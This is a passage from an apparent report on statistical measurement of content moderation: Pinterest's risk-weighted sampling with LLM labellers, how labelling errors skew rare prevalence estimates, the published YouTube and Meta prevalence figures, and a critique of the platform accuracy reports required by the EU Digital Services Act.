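The sampling weight sets an item's chance of selection. An item with a higher chance stands for fewer others, so its weight in the earlier sense is lower. If $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 0, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its score. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every chance above zero. Items without a score, such as new uploads, get a substitute like the day's median, which keeps them in the sampling frame.

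The chance that a single draw picks item $j$ is $p_j=w_j/\sum_k w_k$. A day's population can include tens of millions of items, but a program can draw the sample in one pass through the log. For each item, it generates a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, calculates $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, and keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results. Dividing by a larger sampling weight makes the result smaller, so popular, high-risk items are more likely to be kept. This procedure never picks an item twice, whereas the formulas below are for independent draws, which can repeat an item. The difference is minor when the sample is a small part of the population.

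An *LLM judge*, a large language model used in place of a human reviewer, then labels the sampled items. It receives the image or video frames, the title and other text, and an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a verdict with a short reason. The risk score affects only which items the judge labels, not whether Pinterest counts them as violating.

Pinterest extends stratified sampling by giving each item its own sampling rate, rather than setting one rate for each of a few groups. If the risk score had only five values, the design would be nearly the same as sampling views from five strata, except that chance would determine how many draws came from each.

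YouTube uses five strata, according to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned. Four are ranges of a risk score, and the fifth is for videos without a score. In Barnett's constructed example, 5% of views in the riskiest stratum are of violating videos, compared with 0.05% in the safest. YouTube's method samples the riskiest stratum at about ten times the rate of the safest, although violations there are a hundred times as common. This is Neyman allocation, which sets each stratum's sampling rate in proportion to its standard deviation. When violations are rare, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the violation rate. With 4,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. Using nine strata instead of five lowers it only to 0.052.

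By the same logic, an item's ideal sampling rate rises with the square root of its chance of breaking the rules. Pinterest's score is not a calibrated probability, so no single value of $\gamma$ is right for every policy. For a new policy, the company tries $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ for a few days, then picks the smallest value that yields enough violating items.

### The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator

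The share of violating items in such a sample is far higher than the share in the population. To correct for this, Pinterest divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, a method that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^m C_i/p_i}$$

An item with twice the chance of selection is sampled twice as often on average, so it counts half as much each time. At Pinterest's settings, $p_i$ is proportional to $C_is_i$, so the views $C_i$ cancel and each sampled item counts in proportion to $1/s_i$.

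Suppose every item has a score of either 0.1 or 0.9. The low-score items received 9 million views and the high-score items 1 million. Views times score comes to 900,000 for each group, so each gets about 500 of 1,000 draws.

| Score | Draws | Violating | Each draw counts as | All draws | Violating draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 45 | 1.11 | 556 | 50 |

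The estimate is 60/5,556, or 1.08%. Without the reweighting it would be 4.6%.

For the 95% interval, Pinterest calculates a residual $e_i=(C_iY_i-\hat\theta C_i)/p_i$ for each draw, and then

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat X^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2}{m(m-1)}}\qquad\text{where }\hat X=\frac1m\sum_i\frac{C_i}{p_i}$$

Here the interval runs from 0.64% to 1.52%. More than half of the variance comes from the one violating item with a low score. Finding a second such item would raise the estimate to 1.26%.

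Pinterest also monitors the *effective sample size*, which falls as the sampled items count more unequally. With $a_i=C_i/p_i$, it is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(\sum_i a_i)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If all the $a_i$ are equal, the effective sample size is $m$. In the example it is only 610 for 1,000 draws, yet unequal sampling made the estimate more precise. The margin of error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.64 for 1,000 equally weighted draws. The effective sample size reflects the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more violating items. A low value is therefore a useful sign that a few items dominate the estimate, but it is a poor guide to precision.

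### What the simulation found

Dobi and colleagues tested the sampling on an invented population of 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which broke the rules. The number of views varied greatly between items, and the risk score was informative but imperfect. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items and measured how widely the estimates spread.

| $\gamma$ | Effective sample size as a share of draws | Width of the 95% range, compared with $\gamma=0$ |
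|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.57 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the range by 46%. Without the score, Pinterest would need about 3.4 times as many labels to narrow the range that much. At $\gamma=4$, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the estimates got worse because a few low-score items represented so much of the population that the estimates depended heavily on which of them were sampled.

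Using an outdated score did not bias the estimates. When the researchers made the score much less informative, the range at $\gamma=1$ widened by 63% but was still about 12% narrower than with no score.

The results also cast doubt on the same paper's planning formula, which puts the margin of error at about $1.96\sqrt{\theta/\text{ESS}}$. With the effective sample size at 43% of the draws, the formula predicts a range 52% wider than with $\gamma=0$, but the simulated range was 46% narrower. A team that plans with the formula will buy more labels than it needs, which wastes money but doesn't make the estimate misleading. A more serious gap is that the simulation measured only the spread of the estimates. It didn't test how often the intervals on Pinterest's dashboards would contain the true value, and intervals of this kind can miss it too often when the sample contains few violating items.

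Using the score in production multiplied the violating share of the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues report the LLM judge's savings only relative to human review. Labelling is about 15 times as fast, and the operating cost is less than a tenth. Elsewhere they say the cost per label fell by about 95%, a factor of 20. The two cost figures are compatible if the first includes more than the labels, such as human checks, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The larger change for Pinterest is that studies it used to run monthly or quarterly now take less than a day.

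### How labelling errors distort a rare rate

Everything so far assumes that the judge is right. Let $r$ be its recall and $f$ its *false positive rate*, the share of acceptable content that it labels as violating. The measured prevalence is then

$$\theta^{(L)}=r\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

If 0.1% of a million views are of violating content, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 violating views. It also wrongly labels 999 of the 999,000 acceptable views as violating, so more than half of the views it labels violating are acceptable. The measured prevalence is therefore 0.19%, about 90% too high.

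Better recall would make this estimate worse, since a judge that caught all 1,000 would give 0.20%. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. Recall matters more for common violations. At a true prevalence of 5%, the same judge would give an estimate of 4.6%, and at about 1% its false positives and missed violations cancel out.

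Even a constant bias distorts the trend. If true prevalence halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured figure would fall by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%, because the false positives would remain.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. It solves the equation above for the true prevalence:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta^{(L)}-f}{r-f}$$

In the example this gives $(0.0019-0.001)/(0.9-0.001)$, or 0.1%. The correction requires good estimates of both error rates, and a small $f$ is hard to estimate. Suppose people check 10,000 acceptable items and find that the judge mislabelled 10. The Wilson interval for $f$ runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.15%, before allowing for sampling error in the main estimate.

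This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for leaving the correction off when $f$ is tiny, and Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the example, $f$ is over half of the measured prevalence, so Pinterest would apply the correction.

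The items that people check must come from the same sampling design as the main sample, because the correction depends on the judge's error rate across views. This can differ a lot from its error rate on a collection of test cases. Suppose all the false positives come from swimwear photos, which make up 10% of views of acceptable content, and the judge mislabels 1% of them, so the overall false positive rate is 0.1%. If experts assembled a test set in which half of the acceptable items were swimwear photos, they would measure a rate of 0.5%, and the corrected prevalence would be −0.35%. If only 1% of the acceptable items were swimwear photos, they would measure 0.01%, and the corrected prevalence would be about 0.20%, twice the true value. Pinterest avoids this problem by sending people a random part of each day's sample and reweighting their results in the same way as the judge's.

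Pinterest also keeps *gold sets*, which are sets of items labelled by policy experts, and tests each judge on them before using it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider programme, which also tests human moderators. On one gold set, a majority vote of three LLM judges had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, and its recall was 5 percentage points lower. The reviewer's false positive rate on that set must therefore have been at least 2.7%. If the rate were that high on ordinary views, false positives would far outnumber true cases of any rare violation, so the gold set presumably contains many borderline cases. The set is useful for comparing judges, but readers cannot take a value for $f$ from it.

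Dobi and colleagues conclude that the automated labels are on par with human review. Their results support this more strongly for the vote of three than for single models. On the same gold set, GPT-5 with a basic prompt did worse than the human reviewer on every measure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Changing the model could therefore shift the prevalence estimate even if the content on the platform stayed the same. Pinterest keeps the model version fixed where it can and repeats the gold-set test at every update. If the 95% saving is for one verdict per item, using three judges would reduce it to about 85%.

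When the metric moves unexpectedly, Pinterest has the judge relabel the same items, and experts review the items the judge labelled violating that affect the estimate most. Since labelling errors tend to inflate rare rates, the company treats sudden rises as suspect until this review is complete. However, the expert review can only lower the estimate, because it excludes items the judge passed. Including some influential items that the judge passed would test a fall as strictly as a rise.

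### Many breakdowns from one sample

Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by country and by part of the platform, such as the home feed and search. To estimate prevalence in Brazil, it uses only Brazilian views in the estimator and leaves the selection probabilities unchanged. A violating image with 10,000 views, 3,000 of them in Brazil, counts as 3,000 views in the Brazilian estimate and 10,000 in the overall one. Pinterest can also break down the same sample by the age of the content, or in a way that someone thinks of months later, if it stored the relevant details.

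Estimates for small segments are imprecise because those segments get few draws. Suppose a country has 1% of views, mostly of content that people elsewhere don't see. Of 10,000 draws, about 100 would come from that country, and at the simulation's rate of 1.9%, about two of those would be violating. With two violating items, the true prevalence could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. On about one day in seven, none of the country's draws would be violating, and the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%. Pinterest also resamples its draws to check the intervals, but resampling can't help when no draw is violating.

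Pooling a week's samples would give about 13 violating items and a margin of error of roughly plus or minus half the estimate, though the average might hide a one-day spike. The alternative is to sample small countries at a higher rate, as with the minority-language stratum in the first section, but Pinterest's weights depend only on views and risk. A small country's estimate is also less reliable if the risk score works badly there, because violating items with low scores are rarely sampled and count heavily when they are. Comparing countries is even harder if the judge makes more mistakes in some languages. The same problem arises with transcripts of AI agents.

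Dobi and colleagues claim that one sample supports many segments with "usable uncertainty", but they show no results for any segment. The segments they name as examples do not include language.

### What outsiders can check

Pinterest keeps the prevalence of sensitive violations and the judge's error rates for each policy confidential, so nobody outside the company can check whether prevalence is high or has fallen. The paper does give all the settings for its simulation, so anyone can rerun it and confirm that the method works on invented data.

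The published figures imply a rough lower limit on measured prevalence. In policy area C, Pinterest labels 10,000 items a day and can typically detect a relative change of 5%, normally by comparing one week with another. The sample would need around 900 violating items a day, or 9% of the draws, for such a change to stand out from random variation. Using the score multiplies the violating share of the sample by 10.8, so the measured prevalence must be at least about 0.8%. The same calculation gives at least 0.2% for area A and 0.05% for area B. These limits assume that the letters refer to the same policies throughout the paper, and they count items that the judge wrongly labels as violating.

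### The figures from YouTube and Meta

YouTube and Meta voluntarily publish the level of prevalence, with intervals.

| | Published prevalence | Interval | Reporting axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | None for sensitive policies | 95%, on internal dashboards | Surface, country and content age, internally |
| YouTube | One overall rate | 95% | Quarter |
| Meta | A rate for each of several violations | 95%, or only an upper limit | Quarter, app and policy area |

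YouTube's figure, the Violative View Rate, fell from 0.63%–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08%–0.09% at the end of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The rate excludes spam and livestreams. The definition of a violation changes over time. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in early 2025 to stricter rules on gambling content.

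Google acknowledges in its *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* that the interval does not account for the quality of its human raters. Because the rate is so low, even rare rating errors matter a great deal. If raters wrongly marked one acceptable video in 10,000, they would add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, as much as the full width of the interval for late 2024. Barnett endorsed the sampling method but did not evaluate the raters or have access to the underlying data. The review's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, but its table shows 0.18%.

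Meta provides more detail. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07%–0.08% in the second quarter, and violent and graphic content at 0.20%–0.21%. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper limit, which is more honest than a range that starts at zero. It uses stratified samples for some types of violation, and a third person decides when two reviewers disagree.

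The figures leave out private messages and cover parts of the two apps that account for more than 90% of views. If a tenth of views were outside the sample and 1% of those were views of nudity, prevalence on Facebook would be about 0.17%, more than double the published figure. Meta samples content in multiple languages and is still expanding this coverage, but it does not break prevalence down by language or country.

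Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that outside accountants concluded Meta had fairly stated its metrics for the last quarter of 2021. They judged the metrics against specified criteria, which is narrower than judging whether the reviewers' labels were right.

Meta's reports show how much labelling can affect estimates. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of labellers. A year later, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and said that actual views had not increased. In the last quarter of 2025, the Instagram figure rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%, which *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If that is the whole explanation and the new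 labels are better, the earlier 95% range was well below the true value.

Since 2026 Meta has published these figures twice a year instead of quarterly. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that this would match the timing of the reports that EU law requires, which include accuracy figures. In March 2026 it said that it was starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08%. Meta credits the fall to its use of large language models in enforcement. The fall may be real, but Meta does not mention in its summary whether the new measuring tools contributed to it. Meta could settle the question by having its human reviewers and the AI tools label the same sample for one quarter and publishing both results.

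## Accuracy figures under the EU Digital Services Act

YouTube and Meta chose to publish estimates of how much rule-breaking content people see. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to publish how often their automated moderation is right. The largest platforms must break these figures down by language. The law doesn't define the metric, and it lets platforms choose the sample and the reference label.

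### What the law requires

Under Article 15(1)(e), platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" they use for moderation. Most report once a year. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months, with the indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States".

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a common template for these reports. Platforms now have to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, and explain their method in a text field of up to 5,000 characters. The template has no column for a sample size or a confidence interval, and it doesn't specify which items a platform should test.

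The instructions say platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If a platform tested only content that its system had removed, the test would include no missed violations. Recall would then be 100% however many violations the system had missed, and accuracy would equal precision. Recall is informative only if the platform also samples content that it left up.

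### Why accuracy reveals little when violations are rare

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a deliberately crude filter to show how uninformative this measure can be. The filter used ten keywords to choose which comments to remove from a set of 1.7 million from news sites. Human annotators had labelled about 100,000 of these comments (5.9%) as toxic.

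The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic. Precision was 58% and recall 33%, but accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and the filter did not remove them. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. If only one comment in a thousand were toxic, it would be 99.9% accurate.

Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall instead. The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy, so part of their argument looks at how the term was used in a related law, the AI Act, which was then a draft. The draft's accuracy requirement drew on guidelines from an expert group, and a footnote there warned that accuracy may not be the best metric for every application.

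A footnote to the guidelines behind a different law is weak support, but their argument from fundamental rights is better. Low precision means that a platform removes a lot of acceptable speech, which interferes with freedom of expression. Low recall means that hateful content stays up, which bears on the right to non-discrimination. A regulator has to balance the two, so it needs both numbers. The F1 score combines them into one, so it is the same for a system with 90% precision and 50% recall as for one with 50% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses half of the violations and half of the second's removals are wrong.

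The companies also have a right to conduct their business, so the burden of measuring accuracy must be proportionate. Precision is easy to estimate, but recall requires a search for rare violations, so Wei and colleagues focus most of the paper on making that search more efficient.

### Strata built from classifier scores

Their solution is to train a second classifier that only helps choose the sample and never removes anything. In the simulation, the keyword filter had left up about 1.64 million comments, 4.1% of them toxic. Estimating that 4.1% takes four steps.

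1. Train a language model on a separate set of labelled comments, and use it to score every comment that the filter left up.
2. Sort the comments by score and cut the list into eight strata of equal size.
3. Label 50 random comments from each stratum, and use the results to estimate the spread within it.
4. Distribute the remaining labels by Neyman allocation, and combine the strata in a weighted sum.

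The third step adds one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each stratum. Without them, a stratum with no toxic comments among its first 50 would appear to have no spread, so it would receive no further labels.

The table shows how many labels each method needs. The margin is relative, so 20% of 4.1% means about 0.8 percentage points either way.

| Margin on the 4.1% | Range for recall | Plain random sample | Strata from a simple word-based model | Strata from RoBERTa, a larger language model |
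|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.9% to 37.9% | 2,247 | 1,242 | 940 |
| 10% | 30.8% to 35.2% | 8,986 | 4,965 | 3,758 |

The larger model saves 58% of the labels. Even the simple one, which uses only individual words, saves 45%. As with Pinterest's risk score, a poor classifier increases the number of labels the audit needs but doesn't bias the estimate.

Wei and colleagues recommend strata of equal size rather than equal score range, because equal-size strata needed fewer labels. They also recommend a pilot sample, which should be modest if violations are fairly common. A pilot with 50 labels in each of eight strata uses 400 labels, and with many more strata it would use more than the whole audit needs. When violations are rarer, a larger pilot is worthwhile but additional strata are not, since each would contain too few violations to estimate its spread.

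The simulation was a fairly easy case because the classifier was trained on the same kind of comments it later sorted and because one in 24 of the remaining comments was toxic. If only one in a thousand were toxic, a plain random sample would need about 96,000 labels to reach the 20% margin.

### The Reddit case study

Wei and colleagues then tried the method on six Reddit forums, using comments from December 2022. They chose personal attacks as the violation and all visible comments as the population. The Act would also have allowed them to measure illegal content, or to test only content that users had reported. An annotator labelled 400 comments from each forum, at about 600 an hour.

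These are the results for three of the forums. The last column gives the range recalculated with the Wilson interval, as if the 400 labels were a simple random sample.

| Forum | Comments removed | Attacks among visible comments | Recall | Published 95% range | Recalculated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 0.77% | 7.0% | 10% | 9% to 11% | 7% to 14% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 0.89% | 4.0% | 18% | 17% to 20% | 12% to 26% |
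| r/legaladvice | 7.65% | 1.5% | 84% | 81% to 86% | 70% to 92% |

The published ranges are too narrow. For r/politics, the range for the share of attacks is 6.4% to 7.6%, a relative margin of about 8%. But according to the same table in the paper, even a 20% margin requires 1,033 labels with stratified sampling, and the study had 400. The recalculated ranges are slightly too wide because stratifying helps, but by the paper's estimates it reduces the number of labels needed on Reddit by only 15% to 42%. The conclusion that a few hours of labelling gives tight bounds on recall is therefore too optimistic, though even the wider ranges clearly separate r/politics from r/legaladvice.

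The recall figures are also upper limits. Reddit's public data didn't include complete records of the removed comments, so Wei and colleagues counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice delete many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of their removals were attacks, recall would be about 34%. Wei and colleagues also couldn't separate automated removals from those made by people, although the Act requires figures only for automated ones. They suggest extending the requirement to all moderation, which would be more useful to readers because a missed attack does the same harm whether software or a person missed it.

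### The first reports on the common template

The first reports that had to follow the template cover July to December 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomed them as a way to compare platforms. The reports may allow platforms to be compared on the number of removals, but not on the accuracy figures.

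*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the files of eight platforms. The table gives the three figures each platform reported for itself, without sample sizes or intervals. The next column is a new calculation from those figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that violate | Breakdown |
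|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | None |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | By country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 7 languages |
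| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% | By country |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% | By country |

The calculation works like this. Suppose a share $v$ of the tested items violates the rules, and call accuracy, precision and recall $A$, $P$ and $R$. The system misses $(1-R)v$ and correctly removes $Rv$. Since the correct removals are a share $P$ of all removals, the wrong removals must be $Rv(1-P)/P$. The missed and the wrongly removed items together are all the errors, so

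$$1-A=v\left[(1-R)+\frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right]$$

and one can solve for $v$. This assumes that a platform worked out all three figures on the same items. Some may not have done so, which would be a problem in itself.

The implied shares of violating items range from about 1% to 96%, so the platforms evidently tested different kinds of samples. Pinterest's own daily sampling shows that violating content is rare there, so its test set, which was 74% violating, could not have been a random sample of posts. Precision measured on such a set may not hold for ordinary posts. Pinterest's figures imply that its system flagged 11% of the acceptable items in the set. At that rate, on a platform where 1% of posts violate the rules, only 8% of its flags would be correct. The acceptable items in the test were probably unusually hard cases, so the real figure should be much higher than 8%, but nobody outside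 Pinterest can calculate it.

Snapchat's figures for precision ($P$), recall ($R$) and accuracy can't all describe the same items. If a system makes few wrong removals and misses few violations, its accuracy must be high, and it is never lower than $P+R-1$. For Snapchat that minimum is 89%, but the company reported 84%. Averaging over several systems would not explain the difference if all three averages used the same weights. Snap published its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) in February and a second version in April, and the figures could come from either.

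YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content would mean that its systems catch about one in 670 violating items. That is hard to believe, and YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way. The calculation is also rough, because YouTube reported ranges instead of single values in this part of the template. But the result illustrates the problem with accuracy. With 1.1% of items violating, a system that removed nothing would be 98.9% accurate, which is the figure YouTube reported.

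Facebook and Instagram report lower recall than X or Pinterest, but their figures are more believable. The figures imply a test set in which violations were rare, as they are on a real platform, and finding nearly all the violations in such a set is difficult. A platform that tests itself on easier material will get a better figure, and it can publish that figure in the same column of the template.

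### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok reported that reviewers confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as correct, according to Social Media Today. Trujillo and colleagues found the same figure in TikTok's submitted file. In the six-month reporting period, TikTok removed about 112 million items, and its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review.

If the 97.6% accuracy figure covers all of TikTok's roughly 105 million automated removals, its systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, or nearly 14,000 a day. The figure was published without a margin of error. If reviewers had checked 1,000 removals, the Wilson interval for the error rate would run from 1.6% to 3.5%, or between 1.7 million and 3.7 million wrong removals.

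TikTok's figure was previously higher, at 99.1% for the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and 99.2% for the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. The apparent error rate then tripled. The total number of removals also quadrupled from the 27.8 million in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), because it included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If TikTok removed as many videos and other items as before, with the same error rate of 0.8%, an error rate of 2.9% for the roughly 84 million comments would account for the whole change. A breakdown by type of content would show whether this happened.

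TikTok's worldwide figures are harder to reconcile with such a low error rate. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements were therefore 4.8% of removals, twice the error rate in the European report. The figure for the previous quarter was 4.4%, based on Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The European and worldwide figures cover different regions and kinds of content, and the worldwide total includes removals by people. But some mistaken removals are normally never reversed, so one would expect the reinstatement rate to be lower than the true error rate.

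The recall of 93.8% is even less informative, because it equals the share of violating content that TikTok's systems handled without human review. The company seems to have divided the violations its systems removed by all the violations it found. Suppose users post 10,000 violating videos, of which the systems remove 6,000 and moderators find another 400. This method gives a recall of 94%, although 3,600 violating videos remain online and true recall is 60%. TikTok's accuracy figure of 91.8% fits this reading too. Leaving out every acceptable post that the systems had left alone would give an accuracy of 91.7%, and rounding in the published figures can explain the difference.

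### Language as an axis set by law

The language requirement is the most valuable part of the Act for an auditor, because a platform can't drop it when the results are embarrassing. But compliance was poor. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22, though Trujillo and colleagues say elsewhere that it reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. Pinterest gave no breakdown, perhaps because most of its content is pictures, and under the instructions an item that breaks the rules only through its images doesn't count towards any language.

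Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it used country instead. This hides the differences between languages that the law was meant to reveal. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch and French, so it could look acceptable even if the system worked badly in French. The Act's public database of moderation decisions can't make up for this. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the content in it.

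The platforms could get around missing language data by having reviewers record the language of each sampled item. If precision is around 97.6%, estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 900 labels per language, or 21,600 for all 24 languages. Recall would take far more. If one visible post in a thousand violates the rules, estimating this share to within 20% in every language would take 2.3 million labels with plain random samples. Strata built from classifier scores would reduce this number a lot, but only if the classifier works in Maltese as well as in English.

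The template's language breakdown has rows only for the EU's 24 official languages. Millions of people in the EU write in Russian or Arabic, and a platform could moderate content in those languages very badly without affecting any of the 24 rows. The European Commission encourages platforms to add further breakdowns but doesn't require them to.

### Why appeals can't replace a random sample

In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users choose whether to appeal, so the share of all decisions that were wrong may differ from 30%.

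How much the choice matters depends on who appeals. Suppose that the platforms judge every appeal correctly, and that people with a wrongly removed post are $k$ times as likely to appeal as people with a rightly removed one. If $q$ is the true share of wrong decisions, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{0.30}{0.70}$$

If both groups are equally likely to appeal, $q$ is 30%. If wronged users are ten times as likely to appeal, $q$ is 4%, and if they are fifty times as likely, it is below 1%. It could also be higher than 30%, because people who don't speak the platform's language well, or who fear drawing attention to themselves, may accept a wrong removal while spammers appeal routinely. If wronged users were half as likely to appeal, $q$ would be 46%. Nobody knows $k$, and it probably differs between languages and countries.

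Platforms can also influence which decisions users appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta doesn't let Facebook and Instagram users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). When appealing is difficult, only the most determined users do it, and those who go to an out-of-court settlement body are an even more selective group. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes.

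Appeals are also an unreliable guide to trends. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes how Meta's removals and other actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta wrongly removed more content. In absolute numbers it probably did, but with twice as many actions, one would expect about twice as many mistakes even if the system was as precise as before. The figures therefore don't show that precision fell. A random sample of actions from each quarter would show whether it did.

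### Is the Act measuring the wrong things?

More broadly, Davy complains that the Act mostly requires platforms to count things such as removals and appeals, when only human judgement of a sample can show whether the decisions were right. He traces this to how the Commission drafted the law. The Commission's 2020 consultation listed the metrics that companies already published voluntarily, and the final requirements look very similar.

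He is right about the Act itself but underrates the template. The template requires platforms to report precision and recall, although, as he writes, it doesn't define them. It also requires a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views, which is the prevalence that YouTube and Meta already estimate. A platform can still fill in all of these fields without disclosing how it got the numbers.

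In 2019 a group of experts that Facebook had commissioned recommended that it publish precision and recall. Facebook has not done so, on the grounds that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics. Annotators do often disagree about sarcasm or borderline nudity, and a court may take years to decide whether a post is illegal. Even in the Reddit study, where most of the attacks were obvious, two people disagreed on 4 of 100 comments, which is a lot when only 1.5% to 7% of comments are attacks.

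But a platform can publish an accuracy figure and report the ambiguity along with it. If reviewers find 940 of 1,000 removals clearly right, 20 clearly wrong and 40 debatable, precision is between 94% and 98%, and readers can see how much depends on the debatable cases. Meta's argument also seems inconsistent with its decision to publish prevalence, since reviewers have to decide whether each sampled post breaks the rules and face the same ambiguous cases.

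In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not the law, so legal ambiguity affects only a small part of moderation. This makes the reference label easier to apply, but it also lets the platform define it. A company that bans all nudity can remove photos of breastfeeding with perfect precision, while the same removals would count as mistakes at a company that bans only sexual nudity. High precision therefore means that a system follows the platform's rules, which users may still disagree with.

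### What the independent audits could add

Outsiders can't draw the sample themselves. The eight platforms sent 630 million records to the public database in the second half of 2025, but each record describes only the decision and doesn't include the post or a link to it. The database is also a poor sampling frame. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative but filed only 170,000 of them in the database, and X filed none of its 21 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated, so outsiders couldn't use the database to list the decisions that Article 15(1)(e) covers.

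Independent auditors are better placed to check accuracy figures. The Act requires the largest services to have an external audit every year, and according to the accounting firm KPMG, this applied to 17 platforms and two search engines in the first round. The auditors assess whether a service complies with the Act, and a platform might comply by filling in the template, even if its recall figure ignores every violation it never found. Davy observes that the published audit reports rarely contain metrics that show whether moderation works, and it is unclear whether any auditor has labelled its own random sample of decisions.

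Such a sample need not be large to test a published claim. If the precision of TikTok's automated removals were the reported 97.6%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 24 wrong removals. If the true precision were 95%, the sample would contain about 50, which would almost never happen by chance if the reported figure were correct. To check recall, the auditor would also have to sample posts that are still up, and could use the platform's risk scores to stratify them. At the speed of the annotator in the Reddit study, labelling the 1,000 removals would take less than two hours if they were short comments, but considerably longer if they were videos.

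## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York and Barcelona

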